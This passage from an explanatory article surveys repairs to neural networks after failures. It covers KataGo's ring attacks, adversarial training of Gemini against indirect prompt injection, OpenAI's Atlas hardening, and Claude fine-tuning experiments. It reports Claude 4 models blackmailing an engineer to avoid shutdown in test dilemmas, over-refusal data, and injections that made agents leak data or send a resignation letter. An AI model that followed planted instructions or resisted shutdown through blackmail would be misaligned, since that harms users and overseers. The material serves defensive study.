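| May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. Extra search protects KataGo better against the gift attack than against ring attacks.

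In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the newest ring attacker to the training data. KataGo's May 2024 version had trained on these positions but still lost to another ring attacker. At 4,096 visits, the ring attackers' win rate rose from 47% to 65% to 75% over three successive versions of KataGo. The attackers were different programs with different amounts of training, so the increase may not mean that the repair became less effective, but the figures don't show steady progress either.

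The compute shares in the table include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that served as a starting point, so they overstate how much more the later attacks needed. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version started from the one built for the May 2023 version. It needed about 293 additional GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 that went into KataGo.

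### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers gave only a small share of the training games to the repair because they also cared about ordinary playing strength. To test whether a heavier defence would work, Tseng and colleagues trained the 2022 version for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to withstand the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

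At 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, it also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. The training data still included games from all those rounds. The defence therefore did not fail because of forgetting, which was the main problem in the image experiments.

The final version was nevertheless vulnerable to new attackers. The ninth-round attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, using 26% as much compute as the defence, including KataGo's original training and all the earlier attackers in the defence's total. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. At 512 visits, one won 81% of games with 5% of the defence's compute, and the other won 91% with 9%.

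KataGo resisted both attackers much better when it searched more. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the other also failed at high visit counts. But at low visit counts, the nine rounds had not made KataGo harder to beat. The first of these attackers won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired program.

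Some intermediate versions looked safer than they were. The attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions did fairly poorly, but the ninth-round attacker could beat all three versions even when those versions searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a repaired system is robust.

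The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the unrepaired 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final repaired version.

### Changing the architecture

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes its result for each point from nearby points, so the network might have learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. The original attack also worked on several other strong Go programs, which probably also use convolutional layers.

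Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays as well as top human players at 32,768 visits, but it had the same weakness. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

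A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a network on 24 recorded games by the original attacker. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. The improvement is substantial, but the attack is an old one that the repaired KataGo also handled well.

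The KataGo project released its first official transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones, in July 2026 and began moving self-play to them in August. Their greater strength alone is not evidence that they can withstand ring attacks, because KataGo was already superhuman when it lost 97% of its games to the original attacker.

### A few bugs or endless variants?

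An earlier essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gave two possible explanations for KataGo's defeats. KataGo's concepts might be almost right, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or KataGo might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker to exploit another one.

Tseng and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every variant in much the same way. Training KataGo on some variants did not reliably protect it against others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, since a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to explore them.

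Wu similarly says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Even ordinary fights vary in how many groups are involved, how many empty points surround each group and what spaces it has inside. Adding a ring multiplies the possibilities, so a large collection of examples can still miss a combination on which the network fails.

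On a more favourable reading, the repair made attacks harder and narrower. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, notes that new attacks required more training compute than attacks on the undefended program. Extra search also helps the defended program more than it helped the earlier one. The 2022 version lost 72% of games even at ten million visits, while the December 2023 version lost 27% to its new ring attacker at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues accept that the added training makes attacks harder and may limit their range.

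Someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games benefits whenever it judges more positions correctly. The extra effort needed to develop an attack is a weaker protection against deliberate attackers, because only the first one has to make it. Others can reuse the finished attack program or learn from its games, and a human expert on Tseng and colleagues' team reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

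Tseng and colleagues still think that adversarial training could produce a fully robust Go program if it covered enough attacks. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so the bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

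## What happened when companies updated released systems in response to failures?

Companies usually reduced the failures they trained their systems to avoid, but new attacks and unfamiliar situations still caused many others. Google DeepMind has published detailed results for an update to its Gemini models, and Anthropic has compared narrow and broad training on the same Claude model. OpenAI and Google have described later updates without giving success rates. Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, though that fix may not have involved retraining.

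### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as those for reading its user's email or opening web pages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows these instructions as though they came from its user, for example by forwarding private messages to the attacker.

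Gemini 2.0, a language model from Google, was very vulnerable to indirect prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a highly successful attack on one version cost less than $10 to make. The team at Google DeepMind therefore added adversarial training when developing the next model, Gemini 2.5.

The developers first generated a wide variety of conversations in which the model uses a tool, and added invented private information, such as passport numbers. They then used automated attack programs to produce many thousands of planted instructions that made the model leak this information. They fine-tuned the model on this fixed collection of attacks, whereas PGD training generates new attacks at every step.

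For each successful attack, the engineers also needed an example of the right behaviour, so they ran the model again with an added warning not to reveal private information. A separate model then checked the answers, and the engineers kept only those in which the model ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. If the user wanted a summary of an email, the training target was that summary. Using the model's own answers as targets kept the fine-tuning from changing its style and other behaviour more than necessary. The team combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them.

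To test whether the model had learned more than its training examples, the engineers kept the test conversations and some tools out of the training data, which included the email tool but not the calendar tool. They then ran three automated attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5, making the attacks adaptive. The table shows how often the attacks made each model send out a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
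|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, attack success fell from 89% to 42%. That is a drop of about 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms, though Shi and colleagues call it a reduction of about 47%. The average fell by about 47 points for each tool, so the training also helped against a tool that was not used in it.

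A real attacker, however, would choose the method that works best. For the calendar tool, the best method's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%, which is hardly any protection. TAP also needed fewer queries to build its best attack on each tool, using 2,160 against Gemini 2.5 compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. These tests targeted the model alone, and Google's products have further protections around it.

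The model looked much more robust against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. None of the five tools in those prompts had been in the training data, so an unfamiliar tool cannot by itself explain TAP's 94.6%. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the old prompts contain a mixture of attacks while an adaptive test is a search for the strongest one. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

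The two models in the table differ in more than adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable overall, and Shi and colleagues think this probably helped the attacks written in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. The effect of the training could therefore be larger than the table suggests. Measuring it would have required running the same attacks on a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training.

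The evidence on ordinary tasks has the same gap. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss and cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between chatbots' answers. That score was level with those of other top models at the time, but a model can score well there and still have become worse at some tasks during training. Votes on chat answers are also a poor measure of whether an agent has become too reluctant to act on legitimate instructions in a document, such as a to-do list the user wants done.

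The warning used to produce the training answers was also a good defence by itself. When the engineers placed it after the retrieved material, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 with the calendar tool fell to 10.8%. Training Gemini 2.5 on answers produced with the warning was much less effective in this test than the warning itself. TAP's success rate was lowest, at 6.2%, against the trained model with the warning. However, the warning could stop an agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should be one layer of defence among several, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

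### Repeated updates to ChatGPT Atlas

A company can repeat the training each time it finds a new attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. After an internal search found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI released an update in December 2025 with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards.

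The cycle begins with a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent. This attacker can test an attack in simulation and revise it before settling on a final version. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

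OpenAI then trains the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. The engineers also study how each attack unfolded to improve protections outside the network, including monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives. If they observe a real attack on users, they can imitate it and put it through the same cycle.

This approach puts a lot of computing power into finding attacks, which was the bottleneck in defending KataGo. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's reasoning, but it may still miss strategies that a different attacker would find.

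OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Nor can they tell whether a newly trained attacker would do as well against the new version as the old attacker did against the previous one. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

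OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, read confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions. These precautions can limit the damage from an attack that the training did not cover.

### Turning a few attacks into many training examples

When an attack is already in use, engineers may have only a handful of examples of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) applied data augmentation to this problem for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a language model's safety rules. A program generates many prompts similar to a few observed jailbreaks, and engineers use these to fine-tune a filter that blocks such prompts, without changing the model that answers users.

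On the paper's own benchmark, the fine-tuned filter substantially reduced the success rate of the kinds of jailbreak in its training data, including variants it had not seen. The system also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. *Rapid Response* attributes much of the filter's success against new jailbreaks to the generated examples.

The generated examples may help because a single jailbreak is not enough for the filter to learn whether the topic, the wording or the underlying trick makes the prompt harmful. If the program varies the topic and wording but keeps the trick, the trick is what the examples have in common. As with images, the label must still be correct after the change. A variant that no longer contains the trick is an ordinary prompt labeled "attack", and training on it could teach the filter to block harmless requests.

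By 2026, Google was using a similar step in Workspace, its office programs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that the company collects new attacks from its own testers, automated searches, public reports and outside researchers, whom it pays for what they find. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A program then generates variants for testing the defences and retraining the filters. Google also uses new attacks and generated data to train Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions.

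Retraining takes time, so Google handles the most urgent cases with simple rules that engineers can change quickly. A rule might require the user to confirm an action, for example. Google tests a new defence by running simulated attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with and without it. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that Gemini is no less efficient in routine use, but gives no figures for either claim. Like OpenAI, Google does not expect to solve the problem permanently.

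Google keeps separate generated examples for training and validation, which avoids the simplest form of data leakage. But if both sets contain variants of the same catalogued attacks, a good validation result shows only that the defence can handle variants of known attacks. Against Gemini 2.5, old attacks succeeded 18% of the time and new ones up to 94.6%, which suggests how much validation on known attacks can underestimate the risk from new ones.

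### Narrow and broad training of Claude

Language models also fail without an attacker. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for a remedy by fine-tuning released models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic used the resulting methods to train later models.

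They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so had not prepared the model to act as an agent. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Their evidence includes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the dilemma was called Claude than when it had another name.

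The team trained the model on new dilemmas like those in the test, keeping only the answers in which the model did nothing harmful. In another experiment, they trained it on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often the model still took a harmful action in the test, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The size of the training data is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

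| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though each showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Answers that also discussed the model's values worked much better. The advice data produced about the same result as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with less than 1/28 as much text.

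The difference was larger outside this test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations, and the model trained on advice did best in an older version of these audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training directly on the test is therefore risky, because it removes the failures that would reveal the underlying problem without fixing much of it. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow failure, such as one specific jailbreak.

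Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on these dilemmas. The models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

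The advice's distance from the test cannot fully explain why it carried over. Claude had produced the final answers by rewriting its first drafts with the relevant part of its constitution at hand, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and why. When the team skipped this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour, though the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

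Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not designed to resemble the test. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations reduced harmful actions, even when the tools couldn't help with the user's request. These results suggest that a repair set can be too similar to the observed failures. DeepRepair copies the look of the failures, which makes sense for fog, but training a model on copies of a blackmail scenario may mostly change how it behaves in similar scenarios.

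### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo operates driverless cars in several American cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and wait until the signals are off. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had probably been other such incidents.

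In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to one of its own updates. The cars had a function that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 left that function alone but changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the function could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the car wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way.

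Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. After testing a fix, the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. When it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, they all had the new software, so none had to go to a workshop. With the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. In the recall report, Waymo also mentioned other improvements around school buses but did not state whether it had retrained a neural network, so the engineers may have changed a rule, a network or both. The case is therefore evidence about checking a fix after release, but it does not test data augmentation.

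The school district in Austin, Texas, soon doubted that the fix had worked. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still without the new software, since the rollout took until 17 November.

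The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. A few days later, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it had a suitable fix. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

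By December, school officials had reported at least three incidents since the end of the rollout. A Waymo spokesperson said the company and the district were working together to collect data on school buses (The Washington Times, 2025). Waymo also tested its software around the district's buses that month. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by January, five more in about two months, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 a week. The fix may have helped, but the numbers are small, the period includes the winter holidays, and nobody has published how often the cars encountered a stopped bus.

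Better recognition of buses would only partly address the cause of one of the January incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

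The immediate error here was a person's, whereas the recall addressed a fault in which the system wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus. A car that could recognise the signals more confidently might not have needed a person's help. Replaying the September and October incidents would not have revealed this person's error, because replay tests only the software, not the people who assist it. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of this incident or of the similar ones in Austin.

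In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's own fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

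The fix did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault occurred only eight weeks before the rollout ended, while the new inquiry began almost a year after the rollout. Most incidents could therefore fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates.

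Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. The first incident Waymo attributes to the fault did not lead to a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period. Counts of how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they passed one illegally, before and after each update, would be much better evidence.

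## What does a repair break?

Suppose a classifier gets 8,600 of 10,000 test images right. A repair corrects 14.82% of its 1,400 errors, or about 207 images, but has a negative flip rate of 1.94%, so the classifier now gets 194 images wrong that it used to get right. The net gain is 13 images, which raises accuracy from 86% to 86.13%. Both rates are averages across several datasets from experiments by You et al. on methods that change a whole network. Combining them in one classifier is only an illustration, but accuracy barely rose in the experiments either.

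A repair can make a network easier to attack or less accurate on particular classes. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and safety training can make a language model refuse harmless requests.

### Side effects of the 16 repair methods

Gentle fine-tuning usually caused far fewer new errors than heavier changes to the network. The table shows the average negative flip rate of each whole-network method, calculated from the published results. It leaves out datasets on which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

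| Method | Kind of change | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRepair | fine-tuning on restyled images | 0.48% |
| FSGMix | fine-tuning on blended images | 0.86% |
| HybridRepair | fine-tuning on newly labelled images | 1.67% |
| Apricot | moving the weights towards those of other networks | 2.25% |
| HUDD | retraining on images like the failures | 2.64% |
| Editable Training | retraining with a changed objective | 6.43% |

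The published figure for HybridRepair on CIFAR-10S is 34.27%, probably a typo for 4.27%. The table uses 4.27%, which fits the published overall average of 1.94%.

The figure for Editable Training covers only two datasets, and nearly all of the new errors occurred on CIFAR-10S. There the method corrected 36.49% of the network's errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of all test images. The network had originally misclassified 34.5% of the images, so the corrections and new errors almost cancelled out. About a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong, while accuracy stayed near 65.5%.

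Methods that change only certain layers or neurons had lower average flip rates, 0.94% and 1.72%, but they corrected fewer errors. One of them, GenMuNN, caused almost no new errors, but it corrected nothing on four of the five datasets.

You et al. also attacked the repaired networks. HUDD made the network easier to attack on every dataset, and the attack success rate rose by 4 to 9% in relative terms on the four smaller ones. They suspect robust overfitting, although HUDD does not train on attacks. Apricot reduced attack success on handwritten digits from about 77% to 23%. Such a large gain without adversarial training could be a sign of gradient masking, so it would need testing with attacks that do not use gradients. The denominator of these rates is also unclear. The stated formula divides the number of images that the network classifies correctly before the attack but not after it by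 the number of all images. Under that formula no rate can exceed the network's accuracy, but some of the reported rates do.

The effects on fairness were mixed. You et al. compared true positive and false positive rates between two groups and averaged the two differences. For the face classifier, where the groups differed by race, HUDD reduced this gap from 0.020 to 0.015. On CIFAR-10S, where the groups were colour and grey pictures, it widened the gap from 0.319 to 0.341. The largest relative increase was on faces, where 3M-DNN, a method that changes one part of the network, widened the gap by 44%, though only to 0.029. No method was among the best on every measure.

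### Why correcting one answer changes others

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a training step for one input also changes the scores of others. Suppose a classifier has two weights, 1 and −1, and answers "bus" if the score $x_1 - x_2$ is positive and "truck" otherwise. An image of a bus in fog has the values (1, 2) and scores −1, so the classifier wrongly answers "truck". An image of a truck has the values (1, 1.5) and scores −0.5, so the classifier correctly answers "truck". A training step on the bus image adds 0.3 times its values to the weights, which become 1.3 and −0.4. The bus image now scores 0.5 and the truck image 0.7, so the classifier answers "bus" for both.

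In a deep network, a small training step on example $A$ changes the loss on example $B$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps both examples. If they point in opposing directions, the loss on $B$ rises.

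Later training steps can undo the damage if $B$ is also in the training data. Otherwise, nothing in the loss corrects it, and the network may lose whole abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened to the digit classifier that lost 56 points on clean digits after training on foggy ones.

New errors can also appear without forgetting. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) took seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and replaced one with another. Every replacement caused negative flips, which are errors on images the old network had classified correctly, even when the new network was more accurate. The new network also failed under attack on some images where the old one had resisted, about 2 to 6% of all test images even when the new network was more robust overall.

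In one case, replacing a network lowered the error rate under attack from 41.55% to 40.65% on 2,000 test images. The new network corrected about 144 of the old one's errors but made 126 new ones. Networks with similar average scores can make different mistakes, so retraining from scratch can cause regressions even if engineers keep all the old data.

### How augmentation can harm particular classes

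Data augmentation can raise a network's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ImageNet classifiers with random crops of different strengths. The strongest setting could keep as little as 8% of a picture. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%.

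A test of each of the 1,000 classes for a loss of accuracy found, at 99% confidence, 26 that failed to benefit from cropping in ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Chance alone would produce about ten at most. Seven classes failed to benefit in a vision transformer and none in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, so the problem depends strongly on the architecture.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network then learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy falls on the separate class "wheel".

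Kirichenko and colleagues also found that part of the reported harm comes from the labels in ImageNet. Many pictures show several objects or fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one answer. When they accepted every answer that human annotators considered plausible, the 50 worst-affected classes lost about 1 point instead of 5. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best result. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, and some of the remaining confusions were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

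Ending augmentation for the classes that suffer would not remove the harmful crops in the wheel example, because those crops come from pictures of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened the cropping for the 50 classes whose labels the network had begun to give more often to images of other classes. The table compares the results for ResNet-50.

| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
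|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Removed for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Weaker for the classes named wrongly more often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The targeted change recovered 2.4 points on the harmed classes with almost no drop in the average. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another method that reduced such differences between classes on five datasets.

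These experiments trained networks from scratch, but a repair that uses augmentation can produce the same overlap between classes. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' mistakes on each class. An engineer who checks only the class being repaired would miss the harm to the classes that overlap with it.

### Clean accuracy and robustness

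Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even if the network forgets nothing. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for a simple task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$, for example 95%. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. (Here $\eta$ is a small constant, not the learning rate.)

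The average of 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$ has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average to $-0.03y$, which makes a classifier that relies on the average almost always wrong. The strong feature has a size of 1, so this attack cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

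No classifier can have both the higher clean accuracy and the robustness. In 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right. By shifting the weak features, the attacker can make such an input look exactly like one from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Unattacked inputs of that second type are only 5% of the data. If the classifier learns to get them right, it will get the attacker's imitations wrong. Each such gain on ordinary data therefore costs up to $95/5 = 19$ times as much under attack. If $e$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs, the theorem gives

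$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. This limit comes from the task itself, so more training data cannot remove it.

It is less clear whether photographs contain such a conflict. People recognise most photographs accurately and hardly notice the small changes that fool networks, which suggests that the robust evidence in a photograph is usually sufficient. With $p = 0.99$, the formula would allow 99% accuracy both with and without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks may rely on fragile features even when robust ones would be enough, so removing the fragile ones still lowers accuracy. In that case, the loss would come from the limits of current training, and more data or better methods could reduce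 it.

In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, because it worked like data augmentation. With the full datasets, it lowered clean accuracy, even when each training batch also included unaltered images.

*VanillaBench* measures how much clean accuracy robust classifiers currently lose by comparing them with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both for attacks of up to 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet for attacks of up to 4/255. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because the ordinary networks were trained with their original recipes instead of later, better ones. Only two robust classifiers were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

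The gap has narrowed over the years but has not closed. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a higher average of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine related methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarially trained networks that makes them more robust but still modestly lowers their clean accuracy. Better training can therefore reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but the proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not show how much of that loss is unavoidable for real images.

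### Language models that refuse too much

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may also refuse harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Even a narrow change to the weights can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) changed only a small group of weights connected with refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The model refused 1.4% of harmless prompts before the change and between 3.4% and 11.4% afterwards, depending on which category of harmful request the change targeted. Its scores rose slightly on a general knowledge test and fell by at most 1.8 points on school mathematics.

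Other experiments found little loss of general ability. *AdvChain* (2025) trained reasoning models on adversarial examples of written reasoning, including some that correct excessive hesitation. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 92.8% on one mathematics test before the training and 93.4% after it. On a harder test, AIME 2024, its score fell from 51.3% to 49.3%, a drop of less than one problem out of 30. Its coding score fell by 1.1 points. The trained models also refused far fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training.

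*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares several other safety methods on Mistral-7B, an older model. None lowered the model's score on any of five ability tests by more than about 3.3 points, and many differences were within the margin of error. All these models are small, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

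More refusals do not necessarily make a model safer. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), Llama 3 8B (2024) refused an average of 32.6% of harmless prompts across three tests designed to provoke over-refusal. An extra safety instruction raised this to 46.4%, while refusals of malicious prompts fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.7%. With the same kind of instruction, Gemma 2 9B refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. A method that adjusts how the model chooses its words reduced Llama's refusals of harmless prompts to 16.6%, while it still refused 99.1% of malicious ones. These results come from changes to instructions and word choice, not retraining, but a test of harmful prompts alone would miss most of the difference.

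### Preserving what already works

Replay, which adds old examples to the new training data, helped preserve robustness in the experiments with successive image attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea against over-refusal. Its training data pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, so refusing everything no longer gives a low loss. Replay reduces forgetting, but it cannot remove a real conflict between two goals. Tsipras and colleagues included unaltered images in their training batches, and the models still lost clean accuracy.

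Another approach removes the part of each update that would interfere with existing behaviour. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) keeps updates orthogonal to the direction associated with refusal in the model's internal signals. This aims to make the product of the two gradients in the earlier formula zero. A little interference can return because the training algorithm rescales the updates.

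Engineers can also penalise changes to answers that were right. *Positive-Congruent Training* adds the following term to the loss for each image $x$:

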